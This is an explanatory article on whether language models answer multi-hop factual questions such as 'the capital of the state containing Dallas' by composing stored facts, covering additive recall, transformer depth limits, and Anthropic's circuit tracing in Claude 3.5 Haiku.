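# Multi-Hop Fact Recall in Language Models, and Whether It Is Reasoning

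## Recalling linked facts, and how that differs from deducing

A language model performs multi-hop fact recall when it answers a question that depends on two or more stored facts, none of which the question states. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their stored facts are what they retained from their training text. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin", though neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Texas.

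Someone who knows the map of the United States would reach "Austin" in two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Each step from one entity to another by a stored relation is a hop, and Texas, the unstated item that links the hops, is the bridge entity. The model might take the same two steps, but it could also produce "Austin" in ways that never involve Texas, and the answer would look the same. The model's abilities here depend on how it gets from the last word of a prompt to the first word of an answer.

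### From the prompt to the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

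While it computes, the model holds a list of numbers for each token position. This list is the position's hidden state. At the start it encodes little more than the token and its place in the text, and a stack of layers then enriches it. The models that Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined have between 32 and 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for "multi-layer perceptron"), and both add their results to the hidden state without erasing what was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update like this, leaving out some rescaling:

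h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the hidden states after layer ℓ, and the other terms are what that layer's attention and MLP contribute.

Attention moves information between positions. In the Dallas prompt, the last position holds the word "is", and attention can bring it information from the positions of "capital" and "Dallas". A position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The MLP processes each position separately.

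MLP layers also seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain how with an idealised example. An MLP layer expands the hidden state into a longer list, filters out the weak entries and compresses the result. In the example, one entry in the longer list is active only when the text concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. If a large weight connects that entry to the pattern for "in San Francisco", the layer adds that pattern to the hidden state whenever the bridge comes up, so the weight in effect stores the fact. Real models spread such patterns over many entries, and a single layer can supply several facts about the same thing together, but the same principle applies. A similar connection could lead from Dallas to Texas.

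The evidence for this picture comes largely from researchers who located facts inside MLP layers and edited them there. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes this evidence as strong, but it does not show that facts are stored only in MLP layers. Beckmann and Queloz point out that attention heads, the units that run in parallel within an attention layer, also recall some facts while moving information around.

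When a model is allowed to write out its intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought, it can write "Dallas is in Texas". The word "Texas" is then part of the text, and the model can process it from the bottom layer up like any other word. For a latent answer, the model must respond at once, with no written steps. It computes the score for "Austin" from the hidden state of the last position after the last layer. If Texas contributes to that score, it must do so as the model works through its layers in a single pass.

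The order of the lookups matters because, as Beckmann and Queloz note, attention at a given layer can read earlier positions only as they are at that layer. If the "Dallas" position does not represent Texas until after layer 20, no other position can fetch Texas from it before layer 21, and the lookup from Texas to Austin has to fit into the remaining layers. A model could therefore store both facts and still fail because it identified Texas only after the layers that store the state capitals. Biran and colleagues propose this explanation for many of the failures they studied. More hops should also need more layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in small models trained from scratch, the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops.

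"A single pass" may no longer mean one trip through each layer. According to a press report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, says the journalist may have misunderstood the method or meant another technique. Subramani, in a post of September 2026, assumes that the model is looped. In Subramani's informal tests with written reasoning switched off, Astra could handle questions of roughly four or five hops, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol managed two or three. Subramani tentatively suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would considerably relax the constraint on order, but the model still would not be producing a chain of thought, because the intermediate results never become text.

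### The question in symbols

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triple of a subject entity, a relation and an object entity. The Dallas question joins two such triples.

(Dallas, is in the state of, Texas)

(Texas, has as its capital, Austin)

They treat each relation as a function, which takes an entity and returns another. Call Dallas e1, Texas e2 and Austin e3, and let r1 be "is in the state of" and r2 be "has as its capital". Then:

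r1(Dallas) = Texas

r2(Texas) = Austin

r2(r1(Dallas)) = Austin, or in general r2(r1(e1)) = e3

We read the last line from the inside out, first finding the state that contains Dallas and then finding that state's capital. A prompt such as "The capital of Texas is" needs only r2, so it is a one-hop prompt. The Dallas prompt is a two-hop prompt with the same answer.

A function must return one value, so Yang and colleagues use only cases where the object is either the only one or clearly the best known. Dallas qualifies only under the second condition, because there is also a Dallas in Oregon, whose state capital is Salem. The relation "contains the city of" would not qualify, since Texas contains hundreds of cities.

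The formula r2(r1(e1)) describes the question, but a model can reach the right answer without computing r1(e1) along the way. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models a range of tasks with this structure, including going from a landmark to its country to that country's capital. They could read the intermediate item out of the hidden states for some correct answers, but found no trace of it for others.

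### Four routes to "Austin"

The simplest possibility is that the training text contained this sentence, or one nearly identical, and the model memorised how it ends. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this "regurgitating", meaning that the model outputs "Austin" without linking Dallas, Texas and Austin.

A shortcut, meaning any route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity, is more flexible. The obvious candidate is a direct association between Dallas and Austin, two large cities that appear together on many web pages. An association is a link through which the presence of one item raises the score of another, and it need not encode how the two are related. An association between Dallas and Austin would therefore help equally with a question about the state capital and a request to name another big city in Texas.

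In additive recall, which is less familiar, separate clues each raise the score of an answer, and the sum puts it ahead. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found this in the recall of single facts, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. In their prompt about the capital city of Germany, "Germany" raises the scores of things linked to Germany, such as the Rhine, BMW and Berlin, while "capital city" raises the scores of capitals, such as London, Rome and Berlin. Only Berlin gets support from both. Their definition requires that several components contribute to the right answer independently, differ in which other answers they support, and reinforce each other on the right answer even where a component alone would not put it first.

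They add a toy example from arithmetic, a procedure that identifies multiples of 6 even though no step tests for divisibility by 6. A number gets one point if it is divisible by 2 and one point if it is divisible by 3, and then 1.5 is subtracted. A positive score passes, so 12 passes with 0.5, while 4 and 9 fail with −0.5.

The idea extends to two-hop questions, though Chughtai and colleagues did not study them. Suppose the model has linked Dallas to Texas. "Texas" might then add 3 to the scores of Austin, Houston and San Antonio, and "capital" might add 3 to those of Austin, Sacramento and Albany. That gives Austin 6 and the others 3. Softmax magnifies such gaps, so with these made-up numbers Austin comes out about twenty times as probable as any of the others. The answer here depends on the bridge entity, Texas, but the model never looks up the capital of Texas.

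Composition, finally, does involve that lookup. The model retrieves Texas from Dallas, then retrieves the capital of Texas. Of the four routes, only composition uses the first result as the input to the second step, and so follows the formula r2(r1(e1)) in full.

All four end in "Austin", so we can't tell them apart by the answer alone. But changing the prompt, the hidden states or the training text should affect them differently.

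| Route | Another city replaces Dallas in the prompt | A researcher suppresses Texas in the hidden states | Dallas and Austin never appeared together in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sentence | Right only if training included that sentence too | Still "Austin" | No sentence to memorise, so no "Austin" |
| Shortcut from Dallas | Right only if the new city has its own link to its state capital | Still "Austin" | No direct association, so probably no "Austin" |
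| Additive recall | Right if the model links the city to its state, and the state to its capital | "Austin" loses its lead, while other capitals keep their support | Still "Austin" |
| Composition | Right if the model stores both facts | The lookup of the capital has no input, so nothing favours "Austin" | Still "Austin" |

Replacing Dallas is the easiest of these tests and the weakest. If Oakland replaces it, the right answer becomes Sacramento, but Oakland and Sacramento also appear together on many web pages. An obscure town would make a better test. Biran and colleagues use a related check, in which they delete part of the question. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they also try "The spouse of Imagine is". If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it may be using a direct link between the song and Ono, so they discard the example. The equivalent prompt for the Dallas question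 is "The capital of Dallas is". Another warning sign is that a model gets a multi-hop question right but one of its single hops wrong, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats as the mark of a shortcut. For example, a model might answer "Austin" but be unable to name the state containing Dallas.

Suppressing Texas is more direct, because it targets the step in dispute. It distinguishes routes that pass through Texas from those that bypass it, but is much less useful for distinguishing additive recall from composition. In a stronger version of the test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and got "Sacramento". But additive recall would also produce "Sacramento", since California and "capital" would both support it.

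Changing the relation in the question might distinguish additive recall from composition. Under pure additive recall, Texas supports Austin by the same amount whatever the question asks. Chughtai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some attention heads, which kept promoting "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt asked for his country. Under composition, the support that Texas gives to Austin should depend on whether the question is about capitals. The runners-up are also informative, because we would expect two clues acting separately to produce high scores for both Houston and Sacramento, while a clean lookup gives no particular reason to expect either.

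The training-data test is hard to run on real facts, because nobody is going to find a large body of English text in which Dallas and Austin never appear together. Some researchers therefore teach models invented facts, and *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does so expressly to rule out memorisation. Keeping a pair out of the training data rules out memorisation of that pair, but not necessarily every other shortcut. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models tended to skip the intermediate item on tasks where one fixed shift, the same for every example, roughly carries the model's representation of the starting item to that of the answer. If such a shift took cities in general to their state capitals, a model could get from Dallas to Austin without using Texas and without having seen any text that mentioned the pair.

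A model may use several pathways at once to reach an answer, which complicates all three tests. Yang and colleagues expect this outside tightly controlled settings, with pathways ranging from crude word co-occurrence to multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues report such a mixture for the Dallas prompt. Suppressing Texas might therefore make "Austin" less probable but leave it as the top prediction, so it often makes sense to ask how much of an answer depends on the bridge entity.

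### What makes something a deduction

The four routes are processes. Deduction is partly a matter of process too, but its definition starts from statements and the relation between them. To deduce is to draw a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true, by a pattern that holds whatever the subject matter. The first half of that definition is validity. Here is the Dallas case as a valid argument:

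1. The state containing Dallas is Texas.
2. The capital of Texas is Austin.
3. Therefore, the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

According to premise 1, Texas is the state containing Dallas. Replacing "Texas" in premise 2 with "the state containing Dallas" gives the conclusion, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true too.

A similar-sounding argument is invalid: Dallas is in Texas, and Austin is in Texas, therefore Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The premises and conclusion are all true, but if Houston replaces Austin, the premises remain true while the conclusion becomes false. Additive recall resembles this bad argument. It favours Austin because Austin is associated with Texas and is a capital, which does not guarantee that Austin is the capital of Texas. Vienna is associated with the German language and is a capital, but it is not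 the capital of Germany. Adding up clues can still be a very reliable way to find true answers, even though it is not a valid form of argument.

The other half of the definition is that an argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject matter. You can follow the argument about Dallas without knowing any geography. Similarly, if the blick of Dax is Wug, and the fep of Wug is Zorp, then the fep of the blick of Dax is Zorp, whatever a blick is. The premises don't have to be true either. From "The state containing Dallas is Ohio" and "The capital of Ohio is Columbus", it follows that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Columbus. This argument is as valid as the original, even though its first premise and its conclusion are false.

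Validity is therefore a property of the argument, however a person or machine reached the conclusion. The three numbered lines would be valid even if the model had produced "Austin" from a memorised sentence or picked the word at random. An observer can always write a good argument for a correct answer. For the Dallas prompt, the observer has to supply both premises, because the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" state neither of them and do not alone entail "Austin" or any other city.

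Composition comes closest to deduction because its steps match those of the argument: the model first retrieves what premise 1 states, then uses Texas to retrieve what premise 2 states. Philosophical accounts of inference differ on whether that is enough to make the process an inference. In practice, though, composition of stored facts can be patchy. It may work for cities and state capitals but fail for songs and singers' mothers, depending on which facts the model holds, in which layers, and how readily it can use them. Yang and colleagues found that signs of a two-hop pathway varied greatly with the type of fact. A process that did not depend on subject matter would not vary in this way once it had the premises.

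Recall and deduction give different answers in the Ohio example. If a model is asked to accept both premises for the sake of argument, even though the first is false, deducing from them leads to "Columbus", while recalling what it learned in training, by any of the four routes, still leads to "Austin".

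## Two ways a network could combine city, state and capital in one pass

Suppose a model has got from Dallas to Texas with one step left. It could look up the capital of Texas, or it could add up the support that two clues, "Texas" and "capital", give each possible word and output the word with the highest total. Both methods give "Austin", but they give different results on other questions and require different things of the network.

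### Adding up the clues

Consider four candidate answers. Let "Texas" add 2 to the scores of Austin and Houston, and let "capital" add 2 to the scores of Austin, Sacramento and Paris. (There is also a Paris in Texas, which we can ignore.)

| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Texas" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
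| Probability | 71% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Austin gets e⁴, or about 54.6, and each of the other three gets e², or about 7.4. Austin's share is therefore 54.6 / (54.6 + 3 × 7.4), or about 71%.

A real vocabulary contains far more than three rivals. If 300 other words scored 2, Austin would still come first, but with a probability of only about 2%. With stronger clues that each added 7 instead of 2, its probability would return to nearly 80%. So the method can produce confident answers, as long as the right answer is the only word that both clues support.

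The model still has to retrieve Texas from Dallas first, so adding up clues replaces only the second hop.

### The evidence from single facts

Chughtai and colleagues found additive recall by measuring how much each part of a model contributed to each word's score. The final step from hidden state to scores is close to linear, so a researcher can calculate how much one attention head's output raised or lowered the score of "Berlin". The team also split each head's contribution by the position it came from, which separates the contribution of "Germany" from that of "has capital city".

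They then sorted the heads. A "subject head" drew at least ten times as much of its support for the right answer from the subject, such as Germany, as from the words for the relation. In a "relation head" the ratio was reversed, and "mixed heads" fell in between. One subject head promoted basketball but no other sport. Relation heads for capitals promoted many capitals, by about the same amounts whichever country the prompt named. Performance did not fall on average when the team replaced the outputs of the main relation heads with outputs from other prompts, which is what we would expect if those heads ignored the subject. The MLP layers at the last position also promoted whole classes of answers, such as sports, without singling out the right one.

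Some findings fit a pure sum less well. Even the information that mixed heads took from the relation words often favoured the right answer, because information about the subject had already moved to those words. The relation also influenced how strongly some subject heads attended to the subject. In both cases the model had partly combined information about the subject and the relation before adding the heads' outputs. Preliminary results also suggested that relation heads responded more to the subject in larger models.

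These results come from small models from 2023. The researchers wrote the dataset by hand and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring words. They speculated that models tend to add because adding takes fewer sequential steps, which would be an even greater advantage with two hops, but they did not test this.

Later work on multi-hop questions supports a mixed picture. *Layer-Order Inversion* studied GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions of two to four hops, and proposes that early MLP layers recall a broad range of related facts and later attention layers extract the relevant ones. The broad recall resembles the first half of additive recall, since Houston might come up along with Austin. But an extraction step that depends on the question is closer to a lookup than to a sum. The paper does not directly test whether separate clues add up to the answer. Its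 most striking evidence against hop-by-hop processing is that answers can become readable before bridge entities, but that evidence comes from questions with more than two hops.

### When the order of the relations matters

The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so adding the clues should fail on questions where order matters. For example, "the mother of the father of X" and "the father of the mother of X" contain the same clues but have different answers.

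Elizabeth II's father was George VI, whose mother was Mary of Teck. Her mother was Elizabeth Bowes-Lyon, whose father was Claude Bowes-Lyon. Suppose a model is asked for her father's mother and, separately, her mother's father, and it scores candidates by addition. "Elizabeth II" adds 2 to each of her relatives, "mother" adds 2 to everyone known as a mother, and "father" adds 2 to everyone known as a father. Her parents, grandparents and several other relatives all score 4 on both questions, so the model can't answer both correctly except by luck in breaking ties. Composition avoids this problem because it applies one relation to Elizabeth II and the other to the result.

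This argument assumes that the model pools all its clues. In the version of additive recall that we applied to Dallas, the model first looks up the bridge entity, so word order would matter and the two questions would lead it to different people. For the mother of the father, it would retrieve George VI and then add support for his relatives to support for mothers. Mary of Teck would score 4, but so would his wife and his daughter Elizabeth II, who were also mothers, so the model still couldn't choose the right one.

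More specific clues might get around even this. Transformers keep track of word order, so "father" next to a name could add a different clue from "father" at the start of the question. If "father" next to the name raised the scores of everyone on the father's side of the family, and "mother" at the start raised the scores of all mothers, Mary of Teck would score well without a second lookup. So would an aunt on the father's side who had children. Sensitivity to order therefore rules out a simple sum of clues, but a strong case for composition would also require the right answer to score clearly higher than such relatives.

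The Dallas question does not allow this test because Dallas has no capital, so "the state containing the capital of Dallas" makes no sense. Family relations are more useful here because each leads from one person to another, so we can apply them in either order.

### The first lookup has to finish in time

Composition can answer such questions only if the facts are stored in the right layers. Let a be the layer at which Texas becomes available, and b the layer whose MLP stores the link from Texas to Austin. The second lookup works only if a < b. If a = b, it fails, because an MLP processes its input once and can't act on its own output.

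*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* offers a simple estimate of how often a pair of facts would meet this condition. If each fact sat in a single layer chosen at random, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, three facts about one time in six, and four facts about one time in 24.

Storing two copies of each fact in randomly chosen layers raises the chance of successful composition from a half to about five in six. Composition then fails only if both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first, which happens in one of the six possible arrangements. Because extra copies improve the odds, the paper treats 50% as a lower bound on the accuracy we should see if layer order were the only obstacle. Its models scored no better than chance on pairs of invented facts, and forcing the facts into the right order did not help, so there must have been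 another obstacle.

No single arrangement of facts across layers would suit every question. The capital of Texas is the second fact needed in the Dallas question but the first in "the river that flows through the capital of Texas", so it should be in a later layer for the Dallas question than for the river one. A model could deal with this by storing the fact twice, or by running through its layers more than once, as looped networks do.

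Additive recall has a milder version of the same problem. Texas must be available before the layer that turns it into support for Austin and Houston, but the contribution of "capital" can arrive earlier or later. If a model fails because it identifies Texas too late, we can't infer from that failure which of the two methods it was using.

### What a single layer cannot do

Mathematicians can prove some limits on composition without examining a trained model. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt with two lists and a question. The first list gives the mother of each of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"). The second gives the profession of each of n possible mothers ("Helen is a doctor"). The question is "What is the profession of John's mother?"

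Suppose a transformer has only one layer, with H attention heads. Each head outputs d numbers, with a precision of p bits. The theorem states that the layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

If the right side exceeds the left by R and we choose the lists and the question at random, the layer will be wrong with probability at least R / (3n log₂ n).

For example, with 32 heads that each output 128 numbers at 16 bits, the left side is 66,048, and the limit takes effect at about 5,300 people. With 10,000 people, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. This guaranteed minimum stays below one third however long the lists are, but the actual error rate could be much higher.

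The proof models the layer as a conversation among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question about John. Grace and Faye can each send messages to Xavier, but not to each other. Grace sends "Helen". Faye does not know that Xavier needs Helen's profession, so she has to send enough for him to work out anyone's.

If there are n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to specify one of them. If Faye sends fewer bits, she must send the same message for at least two lists. Those lists differ on someone's profession, and if that person is John's mother, Xavier can't know the answer.

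An attention head in a single layer works under the same restriction. Its output is a weighted average of contributions from the tokens in the prompt. To calculate that average, Xavier needs only the weighted sum of the contributions from Faye's tokens, which is d numbers, and the sum of their weights, which is one number. At p bits per number, Faye sends (d + 1)p bits for each head, or H(d + 1)p bits for all H heads. If a layer could answer every question with fewer than n log₂ n bits, Faye could also send fewer than n log₂ n bits, which contradicts the first part of the proof.

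Questions with a single hop can pose the same difficulty. Peng and colleagues point out that their argument also covers a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last position. In a single layer, that position has to gather birthplaces before it has received the name "Einstein". A second layer solves this problem, and they acknowledge that their proof does not hold for multiple layers. They suspect that deeper models share the weakness, but offer only anecdotal examples. They also ask whether a different kind of attention could avoid the limit, and *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proposes one that does.

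More importantly for the Dallas question, the theorem applies only to facts stated in the prompt, so it does not limit the recall of stored facts. Faye needs to send so much because her list could be any list. The capitals of the American states are the same in every prompt, so a model can store them in its weights during training. A single layer could even store a table matching each city to its state's capital, but that would be memorising the answers instead of composing facts.

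### How many layers a longer chain needs

Transformers with more than one layer can follow chains in a prompt surprisingly efficiently. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task called k-hop induction heads. The model starts at the last token of a sequence and makes k hops. In each hop, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token that follows it. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The most recent earlier "a" is followed by "b", so the first hop leads to that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so the second hop leads to "c".

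They prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Three layers are therefore enough for two hops, and six are enough for 16. The theorem requires only one attention head per layer, and the size of the hidden states does not have to grow with the length of the prompt.

A network can work on every part of the chain at once. The method resembles a long line of people, each of whom knows only the person directly ahead. If everyone asks that person who is next, everyone learns who is two places ahead. If everyone then asks the person two places ahead who is two places ahead of them, everyone learns who is four places ahead. The distance doubles with each round. A transformer can do the same because it processes all its token positions in parallel, and each position can use results computed at other positions in earlier layers.

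Small transformers learned to do this from examples. Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers to follow up to 16 hops in sequences of 100 tokens. Four layers handled up to four hops, five layers up to eight, and six layers up to 16. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate steps of the chain, which suggests that they had learned something similar to the construction in the proof. Written steps are a less efficient substitute for depth in this task, since a one-layer transformer needs at least k steps to follow k hops unless it is very wide.

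Sanford and colleagues show that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k, but only for fairly narrow models, for chains whose length grows with the prompt, and on an unproved assumption. This assumption, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, is that a network of computers with limited memory needs a number of communication rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. A transformer with few layers could be converted into a procedure with few rounds, so a shallow enough solution to the k-hop task would refute the conjecture.

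*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without such an assumption, that a transformer with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence unless its width grows with the length of the prompt. This does not contradict the efficient method for k-hop lookup, because the tasks differ. Here each function occupies its own block of the prompt, and the proof gives each block to a separate player who can send only short messages. The limit still leaves plenty of room for two hops in a model with 32 or 80 layers.

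The doubling trick may not work for stored facts. In the k-hop task, every link of the chain has its own position in the prompt, so the model can start joining links before it knows which ones it will need. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is stored in the weights, not in the Dallas prompt, and the model can't use it until it has found Texas. This may explain why the small models that Yao and colleagues trained needed layers in proportion to the number of hops rather than to its logarithm.

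### Whether the unproved assumptions still stand

Peng and colleagues also give a result for transformers with any fixed number of layers, which depends on the conjecture L ≠ NL. L is the class of problems a computer can solve with very little working memory, proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. NL is the class it could solve with the same memory if it could also guess, and always guessed right when a solution existed. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a computer can simulate a transformer within the memory allowed for L by recalculating earlier results as needed instead of storing them.

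One of the hardest problems in NL is deciding whether you can get from a given start to a given goal using only the steps on a given list. If L ≠ NL, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it for prompts of every length.

In October 2026 OpenAI settled a related question. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes the result as a full derandomization of log space (L = RL = BPL), meaning that random choices add no power to computers with this little memory. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) links to a proof in the proof checker Lean. RL, one of the two classes that allow random choices, lies between L and NL, but its being equal to L does not tell us whether NL is too, so L ≠ NL remains unproved.

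Later that month, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The hypothesis had set a minimum running time for the logic problem 3-SAT, and none of the theorems about composition and depth relies on it. Neither October result decides the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

A computer can follow a chain of facts like the Dallas one with very little memory, whether or not L equals NL. Each relation in multi-hop recall returns a single entity, so the computer has to remember only the current entity and the number of hops left. The hard problem in NL, by contrast, involves choices, because one point may have many permitted next steps.

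## Tracing the Dallas to Austin answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Theory can rule out some ways of answering the Dallas question, but finding out which one a particular model uses requires looking inside it. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced the computation behind "Austin" on one prompt, then altered parts of that computation to see whether the answer changed as they expected. They concluded that Haiku reaches Austin partly through Texas and partly through a more direct link from Dallas.

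### A readable stand-in for the model

Each MLP layer computes a long list of numbers, and each entry in the list is called a neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes an answer hard to trace through them. The Anthropic team therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret, which they call features. One feature might be active on text about Texas, and another just before the name of a capital city.

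The second network is a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Write x_ℓ for the hidden state that layer ℓ reads, a_ℓ for the activations of the features at that layer, and ŷ_ℓ for the imitated MLP output:

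a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training brings ŷ_ℓ closer to the real MLP output and penalizes having many features active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model", which reproduces the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the team adds the difference back in as "error nodes" so that the replacement model gives exactly Haiku's output, but nobody can interpret these nodes or trace where they came from.

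The team also copies Haiku's attention patterns on the prompt (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and treats them as fixed. The influence of one feature on another is then simply the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and the weight of its connection to a Texas feature is 1.5, it adds 3 to the Texas feature's input. The total input is the sum of the contributions from all sources.

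An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes those that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed about nine tenths of the nodes this way, which reduced the behaviour explained by only 20%.

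The researchers did the last step by hand. They read samples of text that activated each feature, labeled the feature, and grouped features that played similar roles on the prompt. The labels are rough. For instance, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

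### The paths to "Austin"

The simplified graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" contains these paths:

Dallas → Texas → "say Austin" → Austin

capital → "say a capital" → "say Austin" → Austin

Dallas → "say Austin" → Austin

The team uses "say a capital" to label features that raise the scores of capitals in general, and "say Austin" to label features that raise the score of "Austin". Features for the word "state" also help activate the Texas features. The Texas and "say a capital" features also have arrows directly to the output, so only part of their support for Austin goes through "say Austin".

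Lindsey and colleagues see two steps in this graph, in which Dallas leads to Texas, then Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. The graph also has an arrow directly from Dallas to "say Austin", a shortcut that they conclude coexists with the two-step reasoning. The graph does not show where the shortcut came from, because a memorised sentence about Dallas and a loose association between two Texan cities could both appear as a direct arrow.

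The direct arrow might also be partly an artefact of the method. Because a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer, it can compress a chain of steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other. The cross-layer version collapsed the path into features at the first layer and hid the reinforcement. Similarly, an early Dallas feature could write output directly to a late layer even if, in Haiku itself, that output depends on Texas.

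Even the full graph is a simplification, and some of its parts are puzzling. For example, one late feature lowers the score of "Austin" just when the model is about to output it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence.

### Suppressing one group at a time

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed each group of features by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had labeled and grouped the features beforehand, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

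Suppressing Dallas weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model answered with the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. Suppressing "say a capital" directly stopped the model from completing the sentence with a capital. The paths from Dallas and "capital" therefore seem largely separate until they meet near the output, as the graph predicted.

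These results are weaker evidence about the shortcut. Suppressing Dallas weakens both the route through Texas and the route around it. Suppressing Texas is a better test, but the intervention makes the feature's activation negative, which does more than remove it. Suppose that Texas contributes 3 to the score of "Austin" and the shortcut contributes 2. Removing Texas would leave 2, which might still be enough to make "Austin" the answer. Reversing Texas would leave −1. So even if the answer changes after Texas is reversed, the shortcut could still have been strong enough to produce "Austin" alone.

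### Swapping Texas for other places

If the answer depends on Texas, replacing Texas with another state should produce that state's capital. To find features for California, the team traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas ones and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When the team then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

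They repeated this with features from other prompts:

| Prompt that supplied the features | Features that replaced Texas | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| State containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| State containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

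Some swaps, all to places that are not US states, worked only when the team activated the new features more strongly. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanism the model uses for the original prompt. The question also still contained the word "state", which may have favoured American states. Swaps that need stronger activation are weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a large enough change to the hidden states can force many outputs.

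Still, the pattern is hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised an answer about Dallas. No ordinary text about Dallas would lead a model to answer "Constantinople". The features that replaced Texas evidently help determine which capital the model outputs.

### Why "Sacramento" does not reveal the second step

The swap doesn't show how the model gets from a state to its capital, because adding up clues and looking up the capital would both produce "Sacramento". The same is true of every swap in the table.

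Parts of the graph look additive. The "say a capital" features support capitals in general, much like the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in smaller models. The Texas and "say a capital" features also contribute directly to the score of "Austin", and those contributions add together. When the team suppressed Dallas, other state capitals took Austin's place, as we would expect if "capital" still supported them.

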